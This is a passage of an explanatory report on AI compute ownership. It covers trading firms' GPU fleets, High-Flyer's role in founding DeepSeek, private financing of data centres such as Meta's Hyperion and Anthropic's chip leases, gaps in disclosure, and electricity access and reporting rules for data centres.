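The other firms on McMurray's list seem to have smaller fleets, though some disclose very little. Quadrature reports 2,000 GPUs, while Susquehanna and Jump Trading each mention "thousands". DRW does not disclose its own chips but rents a cluster of B300s. The list covers electronic trading firms, so it leaves out well-known hedge funds such as Renaissance Technologies.

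### What the chips compute

A price model uses market data, such as recent trades and offers to buy or sell, to predict how a price will move, much as a language model uses text to predict what text comes next. Jane Street may hold an investment for seconds or weeks, so it needs predictions over very different periods.

Both kinds of model can be deep neural networks, but they learn from very different data. A Jane Street researcher said on the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads, that it is hard to learn from a small amount of very noisy data in markets whose behaviour often changes. She also described the firm's move from simple linear models, which add up weighted inputs, to deep networks.

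A simple calculation shows why noise matters so much. Suppose a model predicts whether a price will rise or fall, and is right slightly more than half the time. To be reasonably sure that this isn't luck, its edge should be at least twice the typical random error, which takes about this many independent predictions:

predictions needed ≈ (2 × 0.5 ÷ edge)²

A model that is right 51% of the time needs about 10,000 predictions to show that it beats chance. Halving its edge quadruples the data needed, so a model that is right 50.5% of the time needs about 40,000. A pandemic or a new regulation can make the older data useless before the firm has collected enough. According to Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, the firm's own trades also change the data it is trying to model. Language models have this problem much less, because their predictions don't change the books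 they learned from.

Trading models also need to answer faster than chatbots, because a price prediction may be worthless after the several seconds a chatbot can take. Trading firms therefore put some machines beside the exchanges, but they can train models much further away, as XTX does in Finland. In Signals and Threads' *The Thermodynamics of Trading* (2025), Daniel Pontecorvo, who runs Jane Street's physical engineering team, said a cooling leak could interrupt a training run that had been going for a month. He thought interrupting a model in live use could do much more damage to trading.

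Trading firms buy many chips even though market data is limited, because much of the extra compute goes into experiments, as it does at AI developers. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* quotes Minsky as saying that a lot of the value of this compute comes from "people trying lots of very different new things in the model designs". With more chips, researchers get results sooner and can test more ideas.

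The two kinds of model are becoming less distinct. McMurray writes that trading firms train their own language models to find useful signals in messy material, and that Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI laboratories. Nobody outside these firms knows how many of their chips they use for this work rather than for predicting prices directly.

### BlackRock's Aladdin

Asset managers invest other people's savings, usually on a much larger scale than trading firms. BlackRock, the largest, uses a system called Aladdin and also sells it to other institutions. Aladdin tracks what a portfolio contains and estimates how much it would lose if, for example, interest rates rose or share prices fell.

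The software makes these estimates by revaluing every holding under many possible future conditions. This takes a lot of computing, but it can run on ordinary processors and doesn't require a large neural network. BlackRock announced in 2020 that it would move Aladdin to Microsoft's cloud, which means BlackRock rents the machines.

No published figure links BlackRock's Aladdin to a large fleet of AI chips. Aladdin is influential because many institutions rely on the same risk estimates, and it would be even if the calculations took little computing power. BlackRock also invests in data centres, but as a financier rather than a user.

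### How large are these shares?

Based on the available numbers, trading firms and hedge funds have far less AI compute than the largest owners, though their fleets look enormous in a video tour. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh in the Datacenter*, a blog post about the Texas site, is wrong to suggest that finance AIs "have the most compute".

The table compares chip fleets with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and electrical capacity with the 30 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026.

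| Fleet or plan | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| XTX's advertised chips, counted as H100s | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 0.13% of chips |
| Jane Street, assuming 50,000 Blackwells | 126,500 H100-equivalents | 0.6% of chips |
| XTX's first Finnish building | 22.5 megawatts | 0.08% of new capacity |
| Jane Street's proposed data centre, upper figure | 200 megawatts | 0.7% of new capacity |
| XTX's whole campus, if it reaches the reported maximum | 250 megawatts | 0.8% of new capacity |

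XTX doesn't say which chips it has. Its share would be about 0.04% if they were all A100s, an older Nvidia model with about a third of an H100's speed, and about 0.3% if they were all Blackwells.

If all nine firms on McMurray's list had 50,000 Blackwells each, far more than most of them suggest they have, together they would have about 1.14 million H100-equivalents, just under 6% of the world total. Anthropic alone had about 1.19 million at the end of 2025.

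The shares could still rise. Jane Street's cloud contracts would provide an estimated 307,000 to 460,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% to 2.3% of the 2025 world total. But the contracts will take time to fill, and if the world total triples again in 2026, the same chips will be 0.5% to 0.8% of it by the end of the year.

### What could Jane Street afford?

Jane Street had a record $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, more than banks such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan earned from trading, according to 杨. Renting a gigawatt of computing power usually costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which would be 25% to 38% of that revenue. At $25 million per megawatt, it would cost $25 billion, or 63%.

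Jane Street's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $16.1 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, its revenue for the full year would be $64.4 billion, and a gigawatt would cost 16% to 23% of that. The same revenue also has to cover staff, lenders and other bills.

A gigawatt would be five times the largest data centre Jane Street is discussing, but only about 3% of the capacity Patel expects the world to add in 2026. Even if Jane Street spent all its 2025 trading revenue on renting compute at the usual price, it would get only 2.6 to 4 gigawatts, or 9% to 13% of that new capacity. The firm's two known cloud contracts total $19 billion, while Anthropic has committed more than $540 billion.

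XTX is much smaller. In January 2025, Finance Magnates reported that one of its main British subsidiaries had revenue of £1.35 billion and a profit of £827 million. The firm can pay for its Finnish campus, but renting a gigawatt of AI compute for a year would cost several times that subsidiary's revenue.

### Does more compute bring more trading profit?

Trading firms could in principle grow in the same way as AI developers. Better chips would improve their predictions, and the extra profit would buy more chips. Jane Street's rising revenue and growing fleet fit this pattern, but one may not have caused the other, since market makers also earn more when prices swing sharply and investors trade more.

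Trading firms face a limit that AI developers don't face to the same extent. When a firm buys shares because it expects the price to rise, its own purchases push the price up, so the more it buys, the less it makes on each share. Rivals with similar chips may find the same pattern and trade on it first. An AI developer can sell the same model to a million more customers without making it less useful to existing ones.

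Profit margins on trades are also very thin. Jane Street says on its website that it completes about $400 billion of trades a day, or roughly $100 trillion over 250 trading days. Its revenue of $39.6 billion is about four cents for every $100 traded, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same period. At that rate, paying for a data centre takes a very large volume of trading.

To keep growing, a trading firm must take business from other traders, enter new markets or find patterns that nobody else has found. The industry's total profit therefore limits how much trading firms can together spend on chips. That total can grow, as Jane Street's latest quarter shows, but it would have to become many times larger before these firms could buy most of the world's computing power. Competition could also force every firm to buy more chips just to keep the profits it already has.

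Electricity and construction also slow the firms down. Pontecorvo said that 10 to 15 kilowatts was a lot for one rack of computers ten years ago, while Jane Street now has designs for 170. In some of its older data centres, some racks hold only one GPU server because it uses all the power meant for the rack. Minsky says the firm can't get enough power in one place, so it has to spread its chips over several sites.

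XTX complains that Finnish permits for the land needed for power lines used to take months and now take years. When construction of the second building began, XTX's chief operating officer told Nordic Property News that the later phases were under review because of proposed changes to Finland's electricity tax. Even projects linked to very profitable firms can have trouble with financing. In September 2026, Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* reported that a data-centre debt deal linked to Jane Street had lost favour with investors.

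### How High-Flyer's chips led to DeepSeek

The limits on trading profits matter less if an investment firm uses its chips for something other than trading. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, used machine learning to choose its trades and built its own computer clusters for this. Its second large cluster had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which it bought before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022.

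In 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek to develop general-purpose AI models. High-Flyer gave the new company chips that Chinese companies could no longer easily buy, engineers who knew how to run thousands of them together, and enough money to do research without outside investors.

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. The cost excludes earlier research and experiments. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

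High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s had about as much computing power as 3,200 H100s, less than a third of what Jane Street may have at its one Texas site. An investment firm therefore didn't need a large share of the world's compute to produce a leading AI developer. This would be harder to repeat now because the leading developers have so much more compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was more than 500 times as powerful as High-Flyer's A100s.

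Jane Street could probably still afford to try to build a large AI model. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $120 million to $560 million by Denain and Wu's cost formula. If the run used a tenth of all research compute, the share at OpenAI in 2024, the whole programme would cost $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion, or 3% to 14% of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. The firm would also need researchers who know how to build such models, and a reason to compete with Anthropic, which it already partly owns.

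DeepSeek published the weights of its models, the numbers needed to run them, so outsiders could study what High-Flyer had funded. A trading firm that built a similar model for its own trading would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

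## Who pays for the data centres, and what does the financing hide?

Jane Street and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so others must pay for the buildings and chips before any rent comes in. Investment funds now supply much of that money. Private equity funds buy ownership stakes, and private credit funds make loans that would once have come from banks or public bond markets.

In a typical deal, the customer first signs a long lease. The builder takes the lease to lenders, who fund most of the construction because they expect the rent to repay them. The borrower is usually a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own that one site and carry its debt. If the project fails, the lenders can take the site and its rent, but they generally have no claim on the builder's other property.

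### Hyperion, step by step

Meta is building a very large data-centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In its announcement of the financing, Meta (2025) gave the main terms:

1. Meta had already started construction. It put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm.
2. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs, or roughly $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.
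3. The funds paid in about $7 billion in cash at the start, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta.
4. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling bonds privately to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and a few others.
5. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus once it is finished. The leases run for four years at first, and Meta can extend them.

BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025). A company called Beignet issued the bonds. It owns another company, Laidley, which will own the finished campus, according to *Study*, from the investing blog findvalue23.

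The $27 billion pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta does not list AI chips among these costs, so the funds are buying most of the data centre but apparently not the chips inside it.

A four-year lease would normally worry anyone lending against a building that takes decades to pay for itself. Meta dealt with this by guaranteeing part of the campus's value for its first 16 years. Suppose that the guaranteed value is $20 billion, and that Meta leaves when the campus is worth only $14 billion. Meta would then owe the venture the missing $6 billion, unless the agreed cap on the payment was lower. (These amounts are invented, since Meta did not publish the real ones.)

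Meta owns a fifth of the venture but carries many of the risks of a full owner, including much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, Meta must start paying rent in June 2029 even if the campus is late, although it would gradually get credit for the delay. It also covers any costs above 105% of the budget, or about $28.4 billion on a budget of $27 billion.

### What this does to Meta's accounts

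Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* reports that the joint venture keeps the project largely off Meta's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. If Meta had borrowed the money and built the campus alone, investors would see the whole campus and all the debt on its balance sheet.

The length of the leases also affects how much Meta reports in liabilities. Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability when it gets the use of the property, and it counts only the years it is reasonably certain to stay. If the rent were $2 billion a year, a four-year lease would add at most $8 billion to Meta's liabilities, while a twenty-year lease could add up to $40 billion before discounting later payments to their present value. Meta's leases cover up to five four-year periods. The blogger findvalue23 argues that Meta split the twenty years this way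 so that credit-rating agencies would not count the total as debt.

Meta published Hyperion's ownership split, its cost and the existence of the guarantee, and companies must describe large leases in the notes to their accounts even before the leases begin. But Meta's debt and spending on property understate its expansion. Outsiders could learn much more about the rent and the guarantee from the bond documents, but those went to investors in a private sale.

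### Borrowing on somebody else's credit

Meta is rich enough for lenders to trust its promise to pay rent for years. Many companies that build data centres or rent chips are much younger and weaker, so they borrow against a stronger company's promise to pay.

Financiers have used this method for chips as well as buildings. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a deal worth about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A special-purpose vehicle would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in four American states. It would borrow about $31 billion through senior notes, whose holders are paid first, and $4.5 billion through riskier notes. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would protect the senior lenders if the chips lost too much value. The senior lenders would therefore depend on Broadcom's credit instead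 of Anthropic's. Forkast reports that financiers were preparing a $36 billion follow-on deal with the same design.

Forkast also describes a smaller arrangement for Volta, a startup that was seven months old at the time. J.P. Morgan, one of the world's largest banks, provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit, a promise to pay if Volta could not. This moved the credit risk from Volta to the bank.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave depend on the same principle. Their chips lose value quickly, so a customer's contract is often the best security they can offer lenders. If the customer stops paying, the neocloud still owes its lenders and has to find another customer at whatever the market price is by then.

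Broadcom has gone further with Anthropic and will accept promises to pay instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which an Anthropic subsidiary can cover the rent on Broadcom's equipment by issuing up to $42 billion of notes. The notes carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic issued $1 billion of notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe:

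$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion

Anthropic can use the chips long before it has the money to pay for them, but Broadcom depends on Anthropic being able to pay later.

### How much money is involved?

The largest technology companies still spend far more than the funds do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers equipment, energy, leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI.

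Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, which helps explain why even very profitable companies want outside money.

Hyperion's $27 billion is small next to these totals, but it equals almost a fifth of Meta's planned 2026 spending. Funds also buy whole data-centre companies. In October 2025 a group including BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Aligned leases capacity to other companies and had more than five gigawatts running or planned. Abu Dhabi's government backs MGX, so some of the "private" money in this market comes from a state.

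These figures can't simply be added together, because the $40 billion for Aligned mostly changes who owns an existing business, while the $27 billion for Hyperion pays for new construction. Long-term commitments also overlap. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Those three companies will use the money to help pay for data centres already in their own spending plans.

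They also profit from the customer's success as shareholders. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose rent and the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time.

### Do the financiers decide what runs?

Blue Owl's funds own four fifths of Hyperion but do not appear to control its AI compute. Meta rents the entire campus and manages the property, and its announcement mentions no right for the funds or the bondholders to choose or veto the models that run there. The full contracts are private, so such a right could exist, but the funds would have little reason to ask for one because their income depends on the rent and the value of the building.

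Financiers have more influence before a deal than after it. They can refuse to lend, ask for a higher interest rate or insist on a stronger guarantor, and these choices help determine which developers get computing power. If the borrower later defaults, a lender could take over the data centre and lease it to another company, although the new tenant would normally decide what to run.

Funding from suppliers comes with more conditions. According to Rijo's account of the contracts, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on how much capacity Anthropic takes. Broadcom's interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". These terms reward Anthropic for growing quickly and buying its backers' chips, but they do not let the backers pick its models.

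The backers also have little power as shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. These shares generally gain a vote only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has also agreed to keep its stake to 12% or less.

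Anthropic's debts may influence it more than any of these lenders or shareholders do. It must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This gives it a strong reason to sell its best models. If it kept a model for internal use, it would lose sales it needs to pay for its cloud capacity, unless the model's work inside the company was worth at least as much.

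So owning a site or its debt, on its own, gives very little say over which models run there. A supplier that can cut off the computing power has much more. SpaceX, for example, can end Anthropic's lease on 90 days' notice. That power has grown with the size of the deals between them. The deal of May 2026 was worth about $45 billion over three years, but by October the two companies had signed further agreements worth up to $120.5 billion in total through 2029, according to Forlini.

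### What investors must report

Three kinds of report could help an outsider trace a fund's interest in AI compute, and each has large gaps.

An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it publicly. Outsiders know from such a disclosure that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, holds a large stake in SharonAI, a neocloud. The disclosure shows who owns the shares, but not how many chips SharonAI has or who rents them. A fund that buys into a privately held neocloud does not have to file a similar report.

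Large investment managers also file a quarterly list of their US-traded shares and some options. These lists appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends and leave out private loans and stakes in unlisted companies. A fund could therefore finance an entire data centre without the loan appearing on its list.

Hedge funds and private credit funds give regulators more detail about their assets and borrowing on Form PF, but the public cannot see it. The form is meant to help regulators spot risks to investors and the financial system, so it would be of limited use for counting chips even if it were public.

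The owner's announcements can help, but they sometimes omit the tenant's name. Hut 8, a listed company that moved from bitcoin mining into data centres, signed a large lease with a tenant it did not name, reportedly Nvidia. Its investors could learn what the lease was worth, but not for certain who would use the site.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, tested how far one company's filings can fill the gaps in another's. The newsletter compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and landlords had filed with the SEC that year, and found eighteen business relationships:

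| Who named the other company | Relationships |
|---|---|
| Both Anthropic and its partner | 4 |
| Only Anthropic | 8 |
| Only the partner | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

The four deals that both sides named were with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a company that runs servers around the world, but did not name Akamai in the prospectus. Outsiders know about the deal because Akamai reported it. Companies have to report what matters to their own investors, and $11.6 billion matters far more to Akamai than to Anthropic.

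Even when both sides of a deal report the same item, their figures may differ. Cape Fear Advisors found a $15.7 billion gap between the values Amazon and Anthropic gave the same set of notes.

### What Anthropic revealed by going public

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, outsiders had to piece together its finances from other companies' reports. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, did this in the summer of 2026 and described much of how Anthropic paid for its compute. The prospectus replaced many of these guesses with the company's own figures, but the most important figure came a week later.

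Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the first version of its IPO filing, which is one reason early press reports gave such different totals. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the filing's separate measures overlap, so adding them up would not give the total. Some reporters also included an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic excluded from its table of commitments.

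On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed a figure it had previously left blank, putting its commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and payments continue until 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

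The payments due in the next year give a rough idea of how much computing power Anthropic has lined up. If all $70.7 billion went on compute at the usual rent of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, it would pay for 4.7 to 7.1 gigawatts. This is consistent with Dylan Patel's forecast that Anthropic would end 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts. But at SpaceX's reported minimum of $25 million per megawatt, the same money would rent only 2.8 gigawatts.

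The filing also shows that a company's spending on property can reveal little about its growth. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, the leases it had signed but not yet started grew from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion, and its purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. Global Data Center Hub quotes the company as saying that it reserves data-centre space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments", which leaves the choice of chips until later.

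Anthropic runs short of computing power despite these commitments. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost much more than its long-term ones. This spending and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations led to an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter.

Anthropic raised $79.4 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That is enough to cover roughly the next year of commitments.

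Anthropic published many of its contracts with the prospectus, but blacked out the prices of groups of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the units of capacity behind Amazon's. Anyone trying to count the chips needs these numbers to convert dollars into computing power. Securities rules allow a company to black out information that it treats as confidential and considers unimportant to investors' decisions.

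The filing also shows that Anthropic spent a total of $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so Kahn's $9.7 billion for research and development cannot be compute alone. It may include other costs such as salaries. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving them was all compute, it made up 27% of the total. The remaining $6.5 billion or so would be 2.7 times the amount spent on serving customers, rather than the four times that Kahn's figure suggests.

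## Who gets scarce electricity, and what must data centres report?

Anthropic reserves data-centre space years before it chooses the chips, but the chips are useless until the site has electricity. A company can get a data centre running in two to three years, while power stations and power lines usually take longer, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Access to electricity therefore helps determine which companies can use the chips they buy. Large electricity use is also hard to hide, so tracking it is a good way for outsiders to look for large numbers of AI chips.

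### How much electricity do data centres use?

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity demand. Their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

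The part due to AI is less certain. The IEA estimates that data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Their share of the total depends on how fast other data centres grew:

1. All data centres together used about 415 TWh in 2024 (485 ÷ 1.17).
2. Suppose that ordinary data centres used 10% more in 2025.
3. They would then have gone from 342 to 376 TWh, and the AI-focused ones from 73 to 109.
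4. AI-focused data centres would have used about 22% of the 2025 total.

The 10% is a guess, though it is close to the growth of about 11% a year that the IEA's projection for 2030 implies for ordinary data centres, with AI-focused sites tripling their use. If ordinary data centres didn't grow at all in 2025, the AI-focused share would be 44%. This method also misses the AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

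The official figure for the United States is older. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) still used Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate that data centres consumed 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The laboratory attributed a little over 40 TWh of that to servers with AI chips, excluding their cooling. The US government expects data centres' share to reach 6.7–12% by 2028, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

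Companies usually announce data centres in gigawatts, a measure of capacity, which is the most power a site can draw at one moment. Energy is the power it draws multiplied by the time it runs:

energy in TWh per year = capacity in gigawatts × average share of capacity in use × 8.76

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If it had run all of it at full power for the whole year, it would have used 16.6 TWh, or 3.4% of the data-centre total and less than 0.1% of the world's electricity. It used less than that because it started the year with about a third of that capacity.

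No AI company is close to taking a large share of the world's electricity, but there are local shortages. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that projects seeking grid connections in New York State want more than 12 gigawatts in total. The most the state has ever drawn at once is about 34 gigawatts.

### How a large site gets power

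A developer asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size by a certain date. Engineers then study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. The request waits in a queue until the study is finished and the utility has built whatever is missing.

Developers often file requests for the same project in several places, so the queue contains data centres that nobody will build. The IEA adds that they tend to ask for a bigger connection than they initially need. US utilities and states are trying to weed out speculative requests through measures such as special tariffs for large users (Martucci, 2026, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*).

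In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved a new tariff, or published set of prices and conditions, for the utility AEP Ohio. The tariff requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to twelve years. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and draws only 40 pays as if it drew 85. AEP Ohio later said the requests in its queue had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

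These terms favour rich companies. Amazon can easily promise twelve years of payments, but a startup would probably need a financially stronger company to guarantee them. A developer can sometimes get power sooner by accepting a "non-firm" connection, which lets the grid operator cut its supply when electricity is short. Federal regulators have approved such a service for the grid operator SPP, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

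Many technology companies also sign long-term contracts to buy electricity from power stations. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the owner, Constellation, a reason to restart it. The reactor will feed the shared grid, so Microsoft's data centres still need their own connections.

The remaining option is to generate electricity on site, usually with natural gas. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. However, only about a fifth of the planned American projects have started clearing land or building. Without the grid as a backup, a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Gas turbines are also scarce, since orders rose by 70% in 2025.

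### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus 1 data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024, before the local utility could supply all the power it wanted. It brought in gas turbines to fill the gap. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which works with local opponents, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines. xAI had no air permit for them. That July the county health department granted a permit for 15.

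The company then also used turbines for Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech built and ran 27 turbines there without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the turbines allegedly emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

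In October Judge Debra Brown twice refused to end the case. She first rejected the US Justice Department's argument that the suit was unconstitutional. She then denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

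The rent that AI chips earn helps explain why a company would take this legal risk. The chips usually rent for $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, so a company loses $83 million to $125 million in rent for every month that 100 megawatts of them lack electricity. People who live near the turbines breathe the exhaust whether or not they use xAI's products.

### Who pays for the grid?

Utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and power stations over all their customers, so households can end up paying for equipment that a data centre needed. But the IEA explains that where a region has spare power stations, a large new customer helps pay for them and can lower everyone's price. Where supply is already tight, the utility has to build more and prices may rise.

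In Ohio, the technology companies proposed looser terms, but the commission chose the stricter terms supported by the utility and the state's consumer advocate. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator created a separate class for customers of 25 megawatts or more. From 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they reserve.

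Congress has taken up the same dispute. In September 2026 the House passed a bill to shield Americans from data centre energy costs (CBS News, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*). Senator Martin Heinrich blocked it because he thought it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). He and three other senators had a larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would require data centres to pay all their associated transmission costs (Heinrich's fact sheet, Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*).

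Blum (2026) reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that the House gave the larger bill final approval on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, and that President Trump has pledged to sign it. Edwards cites an estimate from Heinrich's office that data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy. In return, the act speeds up permits for the power lines, gas pipelines and power stations that data centres need.

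### What local governments agree to keep secret

Developers often ask local officials and utilities to sign confidentiality agreements before negotiating over land, water and power. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data centres or plans for them had signed one.

The agreements can cover both the company's name and its use of local resources. In 2021 the city of The Dalles in Oregon sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret. The city settled the next year and released figures showing that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

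Even public documents may name only an unfamiliar subsidiary. A search of Mississippi records for xAI could miss MZX Tech, and a search of Louisiana records for Meta could miss Laidley, the company that will own the Hyperion campus.

### What Europe and the United States collect

The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database every year, under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation. They report their owner, operator and location, their energy and water use, and broad measures of server capacity and data traffic. The regulation keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. Operators also state whether a site serves one company or rents space to several, but they don't have to name the tenants or say how much of the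 work is AI.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, is still developing its data collection on data centres. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, asking each company about only one of its data centres (EIA, 2026). Companies can easily ignore voluntary surveys. Fewer than a third answered a Texas state survey about water use, according to *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026).

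On 27 November the agency proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only combined figures. The notice doesn't list the questions or state whether companies must answer, although the agency's head told senators earlier in the year that he planned a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In 2024 the agency began a similar emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, but Kearney notes that the survey was soon halted.

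Two other federal changes would collect information from utilities. The act that Congress has just passed requires them to report their sales to data centres separately. Where a small utility serves only one data centre, this figure could reveal that site's consumption. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal that utilities report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

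### State rules and moratoria

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers who want 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility if they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. This helps the utility spot duplicates, but the public still doesn't learn who will use the chips. The state's grid operator also plans to survey more than 400 data centres as part of an audit for the governor (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

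In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul stopped new data centres of more than 50 megawatts for up to a year while state officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. Data Center Watch calls it the first statewide moratorium and counts fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict data centres. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. New York's limit depends on how much electricity a site needs, so a developer can't avoid it by promising to run a different kind of model.

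| Record or rule | Operator | Tenant | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Reported but not published | No | Broad type of site |
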